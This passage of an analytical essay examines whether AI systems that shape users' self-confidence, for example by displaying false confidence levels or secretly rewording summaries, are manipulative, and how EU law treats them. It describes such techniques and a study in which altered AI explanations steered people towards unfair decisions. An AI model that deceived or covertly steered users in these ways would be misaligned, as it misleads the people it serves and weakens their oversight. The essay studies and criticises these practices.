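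Trying to move someone towards the ideals isn't manipulation, even if the method doesn't appeal to reason. Noggle gives the example of describing starving children vividly so that a listener will give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. He calls this "non-rational counselling". His more recent theory, discussed in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026), is that manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes.

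In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one of his examples, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She may see what he is doing and still feel guilty enough to cancel. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, a salesman's trick would stop being manipulative whenever a customer saw through it, even though the salesman had behaved no differently.

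Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons to do so. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk now calls this indifference, because "careless" suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan with great care. By this definition, the designers of a meditation app are manipulating users if they would still have chosen its reminders had the reminders given users no reason to meditate, perhaps because reminders keep people using the app.

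### Four ways of changing confidence

The table applies these definitions to four interventions. The verdicts are not the philosophers' own, and several depend on what the designer knows or intends.

| Intervention | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Moving people away from ideals (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open feedback on past accuracy | Not manipulation | Not manipulation if the designer thinks the record gives a fair picture | Not manipulation if the designer chose it because it informs people |
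| A prompt to consider the opposite | Not manipulation if people know why they see it | Not manipulation if the designer thinks people are too sure | Not manipulation if the designer chose it because it brings out reasons |
| An AI that shows overconfident users less confidence than it has | Manipulation | Manipulation, because it misleads users about the AI | Manipulation |
| Summaries secretly reworded to make experts surer | Manipulation | Manipulation if the designer thinks the new wording gives a wrong impression | Manipulation |

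Open feedback is the easiest to defend, but even true feedback can mislead. Van Marcke et al. made people more confident just by training them on an easy version of a task. Suppose a designer picks easy practice cases to make people more confident than their ability justifies. All the feedback is true, but on Noggle's account the designer is manipulating them, and if they don't know how the cases were picked, the influence is also hidden. The same applies to a lender that shows officers their scores next to those of its best staff, expecting this to leave them less confident than they should be. A fair report would say how the lender chose the cases and the comparison.

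The prompt is harder to judge because it asks only for reasons against a person's answer. That may correct someone who is overconfident, but it could make a well-calibrated person less confident than her accuracy warrants. If the prompt appears before every decision, users can easily see that it is meant to make them think, but if it appears only when they disagree with the AI, it pushes them towards the AI's answer while looking like a general aid to thinking. On the hidden-influence account, the designer should at least tell users what triggers the prompt.

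The AI with understated confidence affects what a user believes about herself and about the AI. If an AI that is right 80% of the time displays 65% confidence, it might lower an overconfident user's confidence in herself from 75% to 71%. Her view of herself would then be four points more accurate, but the display would understate the AI's accuracy by 15 points. Noggle's definition of manipulation covers any attempt to create a false belief, so under that definition the display is still manipulation even though it makes her view of herself more accurate.

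Klenk's account leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. The AI's confidence is not evidence about her own skill, so a designer who uses it to lower her self-confidence does not show her a reason to be less sure. Telling her about the understatement would make the influence open, but it might also stop it from working. When Li and colleagues told people that an AI's confidence was wrong, many came to distrust its advice.

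The accounts disagree about the reworded summaries more than the table suggests. In Takayanagi and colleagues' example, a market shock has left experts underconfident. Raising their confidence would make their view of themselves more accurate, so Noggle could call the aim counselling. But the method may be manipulative. Noggle counts "loaded language" as a way of manipulating people without lying, because well-chosen words can create a false impression that nobody has asserted. If the designer thinks the journalist's neutral wording describes the company fairly, slanting it is an attempt to mislead. Noggle has no objection if the designer sincerely thinks both versions are equally fair. On the hidden-influence account, the rewording is still manipulation in that case, because the experts don't know that someone chose the words to affect them.

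### Calibration, shaping and secrecy

Noggle's account comes close to separating calibration from shaping, because a designer who knowingly aims for an inaccurate level of confidence is trying to give people a false belief. If a loan officer correctly thinks she is right 70% of the time, lowering her confidence to 55% is manipulation on this account, even if it improves her decisions.

The three accounts can classify a case differently when the influence is secret. Suppose a lender quietly gives a loan officer more self-employed applicants in training so that she will discover how often she misjudges them. This may be manipulation on the hidden-influence account, but it isn't on the other two, because the lender is helping her learn something true and the practice cases show her why she should be less sure. Most people would probably find this a little sly, but much less troubling than making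 her doubt answers she has good reason to trust.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant of the recent attempts to clarify the concept, but it has a weakness in a workplace because it depends on what the influencer believes. Under this definition, an employer who sincerely but wrongly thinks that her staff overrate themselves doesn't manipulate them by lowering their confidence, just as an honest person who is mistaken doesn't lie. Employees would reasonably want protection from sincere mistakes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other philosophers look at whether the resulting belief is actually faulty.

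Software widens this gap. A company could let an algorithm try many displays and keep whichever produces the most accurate final decisions. That display might work by making users doubt themselves, even though nobody at the company intended or noticed this. Vodrahalli and colleagues used a search of this kind to find their inflated confidence figures, though they knew what the figures would do. On Noggle's 1996 definition, an unintended effect isn't manipulation. Klenk's definition fits the company's case better, because the company chose its method without asking whether it gave users reasons. By Klenk's standard, even honest feedback is manipulative if a company would have kept it even if it were meaningless, as long as it raised the acceptance rate.

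### Arguments for steering people's beliefs

A manipulative intervention isn't necessarily wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, and few people would blame him. Many philosophers accept a presumption against manipulation that special circumstances can remove or large benefits can outweigh. Even when the benefits outweigh it, an honest method is better if it would work as well. This is a serious problem for shaping, because a lender usually has honest methods available. It could show officers their records, or let the AI decide the applications it judges better than they do.

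Some manipulation may not be wrong. The same entry describes the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's view that calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means is manipulation, but that there is nothing wrong with doing it to help people get along. A manager who tells a shaken analyst "you know this market" may be doing much the same. If the analyst really is better than the AI, reassuring her seems kind, and quite unlike gaslighting. But she can hear that her manager is trying to encourage her and allow for that, which she can't do with a summary if she doesn't know someone has changed it.

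A more ambitious defence appeals to epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with how people inquire for the sake of their own knowledge. Alvin Goldman introduced the term in a 1991 article, *Epistemic Paternalism*. One of his main examples is a court that keeps certain evidence from jurors without consulting them. The court may exclude a defendant's past crimes, for instance, because jurors might give them too much weight and reach a less accurate verdict.

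Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij developed the idea in a 2013 book, also called *Epistemic Paternalism*. He argues that people can't be relied on to correct their own biases, because they overrate their reliability and so see no need for help. The evidence on calibration fits this argument. Most of Cau and Spano's participants were overconfident, and telling them so did not noticeably help those who then worked alone. A defender could say that if honest feedback fails, the alternative to steering people is leaving them in error.

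This argument supports calibration by unusual means more than it supports shaping. A designer who secretly brings someone's confidence closer to her accuracy improves her beliefs, as an epistemic paternalist is supposed to do. A designer who lowers a loan officer's confidence from an accurate 70% to 55% makes her belief about her own accuracy worse in order to improve her beliefs about applicants. Someone who only counts true beliefs could accept that exchange, but the court in Goldman's example doesn't need to make it. The court withholds evidence under a public rule, without giving jurors a false belief.

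Ahlstrom-Vij also requires that the available evidence make it highly likely that everyone affected will end up better off in what they know or believe, and that the interference not conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones. Shaping doesn't meet this standard. Nobody has shown that it makes joint decisions more accurate, and a general drop in confidence would probably harm anyone who is better than the AI on some kinds of case. So even a philosopher who defends interfering with people's inquiries without their consent would have good grounds to reject shaping for now.

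Software designers have their own version of the argument. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) observe that deception is common in their field, despite the saying that good design is honest. They think researchers have focused on eliminating malicious deception and ignored the positive uses of deception. They define benevolent deception as deception that aims to benefit the user as well as the developer.

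A well-known example is an early electronic telephone exchange that sometimes connected callers to the wrong number when it failed. Callers assumed they had misdialled, hung up and tried again. The exchange gave them a false belief about themselves, but it is hard to feel much outrage about this, because they lost only a few seconds and the belief didn't affect anything else they did.

A loan officer relies on her sense of her own ability for as long as she does the job, and a designer who changes it can't easily confine the change to the decisions where it helps. The lender gains from better decisions, but the officer may gain only if her bonus depends on them. If deceiving her mainly serves the lender, it doesn't fit Adar and colleagues' definition of benevolent deception.

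### The cost of a false belief about oneself

A false belief that improves one decision can harm others. Suppose the officer who is right 70% of the time comes to think she is right only 55% of the time. If she discusses her cases with a colleague she knows is right 60% of the time, she'll give way whenever they disagree, and her accuracy will fall from 70% to 60%. She might also turn down a promotion or ask to handle only the easiest applications. The designer won't detect any of these effects by measuring accuracy with the AI.

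Defenders can reply that most people already misjudge their abilities, so a designer who replaces one inaccurate level of confidence with another does no special harm. That would be fair if the only alternative were leaving people as they are. But a designer who can change someone's confidence should explain why she chose an inaccurate level over the accurate one. Defenders can also say that shaping changes only a passing feeling about one case, not what people believe about themselves. This may be true of a single reworded summary, but it's less convincing if the system does the same thing every day, because people judge their ability partly from how sure they have tended to feel.

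Even if the false belief never caused any trouble, many people would still object to having it. A person who learned that her employer had made her doubt herself for years would hardly be satisfied to hear that her decisions had been excellent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about manipulation in general: if manipulation were wrong only because it harmed the target, manipulating people for their own benefit could never be wrong, which most people find implausible.

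Another objection is that the person can't fully explain her own decision. The loan officer will say she followed the AI because she wasn't sure of her own answer. That is true, and it's sensible to follow a more reliable adviser when unsure. But she doesn't know that the lender deliberately made her unsure. If she rereads the application to find out why she hesitated, she may find nothing, or may invent a weakness in the applicant to explain her doubt.

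The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, argues that manipulators use a person's ability to reason for their own ends, rather than bypassing it. Shaping fits this description well, because the officer's rule for using advice is reasonable and the designer controls the result by giving her a false figure to apply it to. Renzo thinks his objection also applies when manipulators want to help, because they still impose an end on the other person instead of leaving her free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

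Sarah Buss, another philosopher discussed there, doubts that manipulation undermines autonomy in this way, since the target still makes her own choice. One answer to Buss is that false beliefs make people worse at achieving the goals they have chosen. But that answer doesn't work against successful shaping, because if the officer's goal is to make accurate decisions, the false belief helps her achieve it. Anyone who still thinks the lender wrongs the officer has to say that people are entitled not just to achieve their goals but to understand, at least roughly, how they are doing so.

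An officer who follows the AI because she knows it is right 85% of the time can stop when she hears that it now does worse, but one who follows it because of a vague feeling of doubt wouldn't know when to stop. Designers will also sometimes misjudge how confident someone is, and people who can't see why their confidence has changed will struggle to notice that the system has changed it in the wrong direction.

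### Nudges and boosts

A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the word, is a subtle change in how a choice is presented, meant to steer people toward better choices without forcing them, such as putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. In *Nudging and Boosting*, Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff (2017) contrast this with a boost, which improves people's ability to decide for themselves. Teaching patients to restate a 1% risk as ten people in every thousand is a boost, because they can use the method on any risk they read about.

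Two differences help distinguish nudges from boosts. The effect of a nudge should normally stop when the nudge is removed, because the person hasn't learned anything, while the effect of a boost should last. A boost also needs people to cooperate, since nobody can learn a skill without knowingly practising it, whereas a nudge can work on people who don't know it is there.

Ma and colleagues intend calibration as a boost. Feedback on past accuracy has the right form for one, because it is open, requires effort, and is meant to teach people something they can use without the interface. Cau and Spano's results suggest that it may not succeed. An attempted boost that teaches nothing is still honest, but it lacks the advantage of leaving people more capable.

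The prompt to consider the opposite could be a boost or a nudge. It is a boost if people learn to question their first answers without being prompted. Otherwise it works more like a nudge, though a very open one that gets people to think instead of bypassing their thinking. The reminders that Cau and Spano suggest are also nudges, even though they aim at calibration, so efforts to calibrate self-confidence can be either boosts or nudges.

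Shaping can't be a boost when its target is inaccurate, because a false belief about one's ability is not a skill. The effect may last, as the fake scores in the experiments by Van Marcke et al. show, but only as a mistaken belief. Rewording summaries doesn't quite fit the definition of a nudge either, because a nudge is supposed to change how people encounter a choice, and slanted wording may change what they think the facts are.

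Training with a cautious AI is the hardest case to classify. In the experiment with pictures of white blood cells, it produced a lasting improvement, as a boost should, but it used misleading figures to do so. If a hospital told trainees beforehand that the practice AI was deliberately cautious, and the training still worked, there would be little to object to. If the training worked only on trainees who believed the figures, the hospital would have to decide whether giving them a more accurate view of themselves justified misleading them about the AI. It would presumably also have to correct what they believed about the AI before they used it on patients.

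A nudge isn't necessarily acceptable. A surgeon can nudge patients towards an operation by saying that it has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on which of the psychological mechanisms behind nudges make them manipulative, but it rejects the defence that some such influence is unavoidable.

### Whether people would endorse it

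The best reply to all these objections is that people who make decisions for a living want to get them right. If having slightly too much or too little self-confidence would help, they might well approve of it, and the designer would then only be helping them do what they already want. People do something similar to themselves when they set a clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late.

But someone who sets her own clock fast has agreed to it. Actual endorsement means the person knew what the designer proposed to do and said yes. Hypothetical endorsement means only that the designer thinks she would say yes if asked. Doctors rely on hypothetical endorsement when they treat an unconscious patient, because they can't ask, but a lender can ask its officers. If it doesn't ask because it expects them to refuse, it can't also claim that they would agree. If the method works only on people who don't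 know about it, the lender could still ask for permission in general terms, without saying when or how it will use the method.

Whether people would endorse a change to their self-confidence also depends on how it is described. Nearly every officer would agree to "help me make more accurate decisions", but fewer might agree to "make me think I am worse at my job than I am". People also want more from their work than accuracy, and some of Almog's freelancers apparently preferred looking confident to being right. A designer may think this is a poor preference, but she can't ignore it and still claim to be giving people what they want.

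Any claim about what someone would endorse should take the alternatives into account. Suppose the AI is right more often than the officer on every kind of application. The lender could tell her so and ask her to accept the AI's answer whenever she disagrees with it. If she agrees to that rule and can keep to it, the lender doesn't need to shape her confidence. If she rejects the rule, the lender has good evidence that she would also reject a hidden method of getting her to follow it.

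An officer might agree to the rule but be unable to follow it when she has a strong hunch, so she keeps her own answer and regrets it later. In a similar example from the encyclopedia, Irving manipulates Tonya into keeping to her own decision to leave an abusive partner. It seems plausible that he was right to do this, but that helping her honestly would have been better. If the officer asked the lender to lower her confidence, knowing it would then be inaccurate, the case for doing so would be about as strong as it can get. Even then, the lender could help her keep to her rule without misleading her, by entering the AI's answer as the default and asking her to write a reason for changing it.

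Consent matters differently under each of the three accounts. If the officer agrees in advance, the influence is less hidden, though she still won't know which of her doubts are her own. On Noggle's account, the lender is still manipulating her because it is trying to give her a false belief, but the manipulation may no longer be wrong, just as it isn't wrong for a magician to fool a willing audience. Klenk can say much the same, since he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition.

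Approval after the fact is weaker evidence. Lowering people's confidence may make them more willing to believe they needed guidance, so their approval could be a result of the intervention. To avoid this, the lender would have to ask for approval before it changed anything.

### Decisions that affect other people

Paternalism can justify changing someone's confidence only if the change benefits that person. It may benefit an investor managing her own savings. But a radiologist's decisions mostly affect patients, and a loan officer's affect applicants and the lender. Changing the radiologist's or loan officer's confidence uses their beliefs to help others, so a defence of it has to rest on what those others gain.

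The gain could be large. If an intervention made radiologists two percentage points more accurate, they would read 200 more scans correctly in every 10,000. A doctor's interest in an accurate view of her own ability can look small compared with missed cancers. She also has less claim to decide in her own way than someone choosing for herself, because she has accepted a duty to patients. If shaping doctors' self-confidence were the only way to achieve this gain, it would be hard to condemn.

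But it is rarely the only way. The hospital could divide the work differently or, if a single doctor has to make the decision, show her the AI's record next to her own. The argument that patients benefit applies equally to these methods, and they don't require anyone to mislead her.

It also matters whether the person or the designer knows more. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two objections to manipulation. The Kantian objection is that it insults people's dignity and takes away their agency. The welfarist objection is that it replaces the choices of people who probably know their own situation with those of outsiders who probably don't. The welfarist objection is strong when the choice is about someone's own life. It is weaker when a hospital has thousands of past readings by a radiologist who remembers only a few of them, because the hospital may know her accuracy better than she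 does. But she may know something about today's patient that isn't in any record, and a designer who makes her doubt herself may keep her from using it.

Patients also rely directly on their doctors' confidence. Suppose a doctor is right about a condition 65% of the time, and a system has made her feel 90% sure so that she won't defer to a weak AI. Her patient asks how certain she is, she says she is almost sure, and he agrees to an operation he would have refused at 65%. The system may have improved the diagnosis and still misled the patient about how much to rely on it. To prevent that, the hospital would have to warn patients not to trust how sure their doctor sounds, and the doctor would almost certainly find out.

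## Consent, responsibility and the law

A doctor who finds out that a system has been raising her confidence may stop trusting how sure she feels, and the method may then stop working. But staff can't give informed consent to a method that nobody has described to them. If telling staff about the method makes it fail, a hospital can't have both their informed consent and the method's benefits.

### Whether people still respond once they know

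Research on nudges offers the nearest evidence. In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that nudges "work best in the dark". *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pooling data from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. An experiment of this kind might offer everyone the same pre-selected option, such as a donation, and tell only half that the researchers chose it to encourage giving.

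| Effects on behaviour | Difference made by disclosure (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 effects | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| 45 effects of rearranging the options, mostly through defaults | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.28 |
| 9 effects of changing the information people see | −0.06 | −0.19 to 0.06 |
| 14 effects from preregistered studies | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 |

On average, disclosed nudges worked slightly better than hidden ones, but this advantage may not be real. One correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects turns it into a disadvantage of 0.09, while another raises it to 0.40. In the experiments that also had a group without any nudge, disclosure made no significant difference. Bruns and colleagues note that some disclosures explicitly asked participants to help the researchers, which may have made them more cooperative. Disclosure had almost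 no effect in the only two field studies.

These results make it unlikely that disclosure ruins a default, but they are weak evidence about whether it ruins an attempt to lower self-confidence. A default can keep working when people know about it because accepting it is still the easiest thing to do. But a loan officer whose confidence has been lowered follows the AI because she takes her doubt as a sign that her answer is weak, and once she learns that the lender caused the doubt, she has a good reason to ignore it. A reworded summary is closer to the nudges that change information, which account for only nine of the effects.

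In the experiment with city photographs, learning that the AI's confidence figures were wrong led people to reject more good advice. Honest feedback, like the graph shown to the blackjack players, doesn't have this problem because it works by giving people accurate information.

A notice can also be true but uninformative. Bruns and colleagues distinguish between disclosing that a nudge exists, what it aims to achieve, how it works and who is behind it. A lender could tell its officers that "this screen helps you make good use of AI", but to consent, they would need to know whether the system raises or lowers their confidence and whether it aims for an accurate level. Researchers could test whether shaping confidence still works after people are told this by giving two groups the same reworded summaries and explaining the rewording to only one.

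### Consent at work

A full explanation doesn't ensure that employees consent freely. An employer may require staff to use a tool, and an officer who refuses may worry about her bonus or her job. Refusing could also make her look like the kind of overconfident employee the system is meant for. The freelancers in Almog's study used AI differently when an evaluator could see them using it, so officers might well agree to things they dislike if managers could see who had refused.

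The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which interpret part of the EU's main law on AI, treat consent as one difference between persuasion and manipulation. For example, a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if it is open about them and users freely choose it. A language learner can easily pick another app, but a loan officer may have to change jobs to avoid her lender's system. To get real consent, the lender would have to offer an ordinary version of the AI on equal terms, keep managers from seeing who uses which version, and let people change their minds.

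Employers can require staff to attend training, get a second signature on large loans or accept the AI's answer on certain applications without asking for each person's consent. A loan officer knows about such rules and can argue against them. Compulsory feedback on her past accuracy is similar. She may dislike it, but it is ordinary supervision. An employer's right to direct her work doesn't so easily extend to giving her a false view of her own ability, which she will take to her next job.

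A union or works council could negotiate for the staff. Its representatives could inspect the method in detail without every officer learning when it is active, and no officer would have to refuse alone. This seems the most promising form of consent for a method that has to stay partly hidden. Colleagues can agree to a rule that binds everyone, but they probably cannot give the lender permission to mislead one officer about herself.

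### Predicting confidence from personal traits

Takayanagi and colleagues' predictor relies partly on personal traits, but it predicts whether someone will feel sure, not whether they are overconfident. If two officers are both 80% sure, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, the predictor could treat them alike. A system would need their past results to tell them apart, and with enough of those it would have little need for their age or personality.

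Using traits such as age to predict overconfidence is most tempting for new staff, who have no record yet, but the prediction then depends entirely on group averages. Suppose 60% of officers over 50 and 40% of younger ones are overconfident. A system that lowers the confidence of everyone over 50 would wrongly lower it for 40% of them and would miss the 40% of younger officers who are overconfident. Two officers with identical ability would see different summaries because of their age.

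Changing people's self-confidence could break other laws even if the AI Act allows it. The European Commission says a system can be lawful under the Act and still be discriminatory or lack a legal basis for using personal data. Its examples of manipulative techniques also include persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data, if they lead to significant harm.

Using sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, would be even harder to justify. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to let more organisations use such data to detect and correct bias, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. But the use must be strictly necessary, and an officer's overconfidence in her own forecasts would not usually qualify, because the amendment covers only biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination.

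The Act also prohibits emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons. This might apply to a system that infers doubt from people's faces or voices, though it is unclear whether self-confidence counts as an emotion.

### Who benefits from a model of the user

A company that can predict how people will respond to a system can use that knowledge to help or exploit them. Li and Yin (2024) tried both in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They first collected decisions from 272 people who predicted incomes or reoffending, or judged whether a text was biased or toxic. Each person saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each feature had contributed to it. Li and Yin used these decisions to model how people respond to explanations, then altered the explanations, but not the recommendations, to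 steer people towards chosen answers.

Nearly 1,200 new participants saw either standard or altered explanations. In one test, the researchers tried to make decisions unfair, for example by steering people to predict that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Decisions became significantly less fair by at least one of two measures on three of the four tasks. In another test, the researchers steered people towards the answer obtained by combining human and AI judgments. Accuracy rose significantly on three tasks but not on the toxicity task, where people who saw standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

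Participants rated the altered and standard explanations similarly for usefulness, transparency and other qualities. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong. That is plausible, but ratings are an indirect test, and each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with. The researchers also separately recruited the people who saw the helpful explanations, which makes the gain in accuracy less certain than the loss of fairness.

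Li and Yin altered explanations, but a system that alters self-confidence would need a similar model of its users. Its operator could go from helping users to exploiting them just by changing what the system optimizes for. A lender might start by optimizing for accurate decisions, then switch to more approvals in a slow quarter. A broker paid per trade might want to make its clients more confident, because the more confident blackjack players bet more. If people are as bad at noticing such changes as Li and Yin think, users couldn't protect themselves.

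Li and Yin call for better protection of the data that such models depend on. A lender could also state the system's target in writing, have an outsider check it, and regularly tell staff whether their decisions have improved.

### Responsibility for the final decision

Suppose a radiologist correctly spots a tumour, but a system has lowered her confidence, so she accepts the AI's wrong all-clear. The hospital can say that a human made the final decision. This is true in one sense, because she could have kept her answer and she alone signed the report. But people usually need to understand what they are doing to be fully responsible for it, and she didn't know that the system, rather than the scan, had caused her doubt.

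She may still be partly to blame if she skipped a required second look or ignored an obvious sign, but the hospital can't use her signature to shift a risk it created onto her. The same goes for an investor who trades too heavily after a broker's system made him more confident. He may have agreed to take responsibility for his own judgment, but not for the broker's secret efforts to change it.

The hospital might reply that nobody can prove the system caused this particular error. The acceptance rates from the stock-forecasting experiment illustrate how often the system would be the cause. Suppose doctors read 10,000 scans and are right on 65% of them, the AI is right on 75%, and their errors are independent. On about 1,625 scans, only the doctor is right. If doctors are confident half the time, they will give up their right answer on about 520 of these. If the system makes them unsure every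 time, the number rises to about 700. The system therefore causes about 180 of the 700 errors, assuming it never makes a doctor keep an answer she would otherwise have given up.

For each of those 700 patients, the chance that the system harmed them is about 26%. If a court required each patient to show that the system more likely than not harmed them, all 700 would lose, even though the hospital could calculate that the system had harmed about 180 of them. Doctors would also accept the AI's right answer on about 175 other scans that they would otherwise have misread, so overall accuracy would hardly change and the hospital might not notice the harm.

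It therefore makes more sense to hold the hospital responsible for its decision to use the system than to search for the cause of each error. The hospital should have to show that it tested the system's effects beforehand, and to keep a record of what each doctor saw and what effect the system was meant to have. The radiologist would need that record to defend herself.

In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the researcher Johannes Walter criticises people who treat human oversight as a cure for every problem with AI. Shaping self-confidence gives them even less reason to trust oversight, because the system influences the person who is supposed to check it. The EU's AI Act doesn't settle who must compensate the patient. The European Commission explains that other EU and national laws determine who is liable and who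 has to prove fault.

### The EU ban on manipulative and deceptive AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The article prohibits a practice only if it meets all four conditions. The European Commission's guidelines explain these conditions but don't bind the courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

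The first condition is that someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers the company that builds a system to shape people's self-confidence and the hospital or lender that uses it. The ban would not apply to a lender that lowered its officers' confidence with printed league tables, because it wouldn't be using AI to do so.

The system must also use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Subliminal techniques work outside people's awareness, like images shown too briefly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, often by exploiting biases. The company doesn't have to intend any harm. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. An AI that is right 80% of the time but displays 65% confidence fits that description well.

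Slanted summaries are harder to classify because every fact in them may be true. But the European Commission notes that, under EU consumer law, a company can mislead people even with accurate information by the way it presents it. Open feedback on past accuracy looks like lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as transparent and as helping people make up their own minds.

The ban can also cover a system that learns to manipulate or deceive people without anyone planning it. The Commission would not count the manipulation as purposeful if it is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. But a company that lets an algorithm search for the most effective display can't defend itself just by saying it never meant to make users doubt themselves.

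The third condition is that the technique substantially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to. It must impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently from how they otherwise would. In the Commission's view, an informed decision includes understanding how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. Officers who don't know that a system is lowering their confidence lack that understanding. But minor effects don't count, and wording had only a small effect on confidence in the stock-forecasting experiment. One reworded summary would probably not meet the condition, though a system that influenced every decision for a year might.

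Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to cause it. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it can fall on someone other than the user. A missed tumour therefore counts as harm to the patient, even though the system influenced only the doctor.

Much confidence shaping might escape the ban at this point. The Commission's example is a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, which falls outside the ban because the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. A company could make the same argument for a shaping system that improves decisions. But the smokers who suffer the discomfort also get the benefit. The hospital's system would harm some patients and help others, and the smoking example doesn't settle whether that is acceptable.

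Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

### Automation bias and Article 14

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, explains that providers must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI's output.

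This duty does not yet apply in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed it until 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. Ordinary stock forecasting is not on that list. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the duty applies from 2 August 2028. The amendments didn't change the wording of Article 14 or Article 5(1)(a). The new bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 concern sexual images.

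A lending system already in use when the rules begin to apply will have to comply with the duty only if its design later changes significantly or if public authorities are meant to use it. The Commission can also limit the duty for some products if other EU laws protect people at least as well.

Even when it applies, Article 14 will address only one kind of mistake, relying too much on AI. Almog's freelancers relied too little on an AI that was 30 percentage points more accurate than they were. If a warning about automation bias made them ten percentage points less likely to accept the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, their final accuracy would fall by three points. Making people aware of automation bias also does not stop a hospital from lowering their confidence, since the hospital could warn its radiologists about the bias on the same screen that makes them doubt themselves.

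*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers, because people's reliance on AI also depends on the system's design and on where they use it. A lender, for example, decides how much time its officers have and whether to penalise them for overruling the AI. The paper also predicts that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

Providers and deployers already have a weaker duty to take measures that support their staff's knowledge of AI, though they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Calibration training could be one such measure, but the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amended article contains no duty to teach people how accurate their own judgments are.

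### Rules on information for investors

Reworded earnings summaries may also come under financial law. Article 24(3) of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, requires all information that an investment firm addresses to clients to be fair, clear and not misleading. Unlike the AI Act's ban, this rule doesn't require significant harm. If a broker gave a nervous client a rosier summary than it gave a calm client, based on the same facts, it would struggle to show that both summaries were fair. Telling clients about the rewording would help only if the summaries were still fair and clear.

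But the rule protects a firm's clients, not its staff. The readers in Takayanagi and colleagues' example are experienced analysts, so their employer could reword the internal summaries they read without breaking the rule. The rule would apply if those analysts passed the slanted wording on to clients.

| Practice | Position under these EU rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open feedback on past accuracy | Outside the AI Act's ban if it is accurate and fair |
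| An AI that displays false confidence | Probably deceptive, but banned only if it substantially distorts decisions and is likely to cause significant harm |
| Slanted summaries for clients | Unlawful if misleading, even without significant harm |
| Slanted summaries for a firm's own analysts | Unclear under the AI Act, and outside the investor rule |
| Hidden shaping that makes decisions more accurate | Probably allowed under the AI Act if significant harm is unlikely |

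The ban would most clearly cover a hospital that secretly made its doctors defer to an AI it knew to be worse than they were, and so put patients at serious risk. The hardest case would be a lender whose hidden system worked. Its officers might make better decisions without significant harm to any applicant, and still object strongly if they found out. They would then have to rely mainly on data-protection, employment and discrimination laws, which were not written to deal with changes to people's self-confidence.
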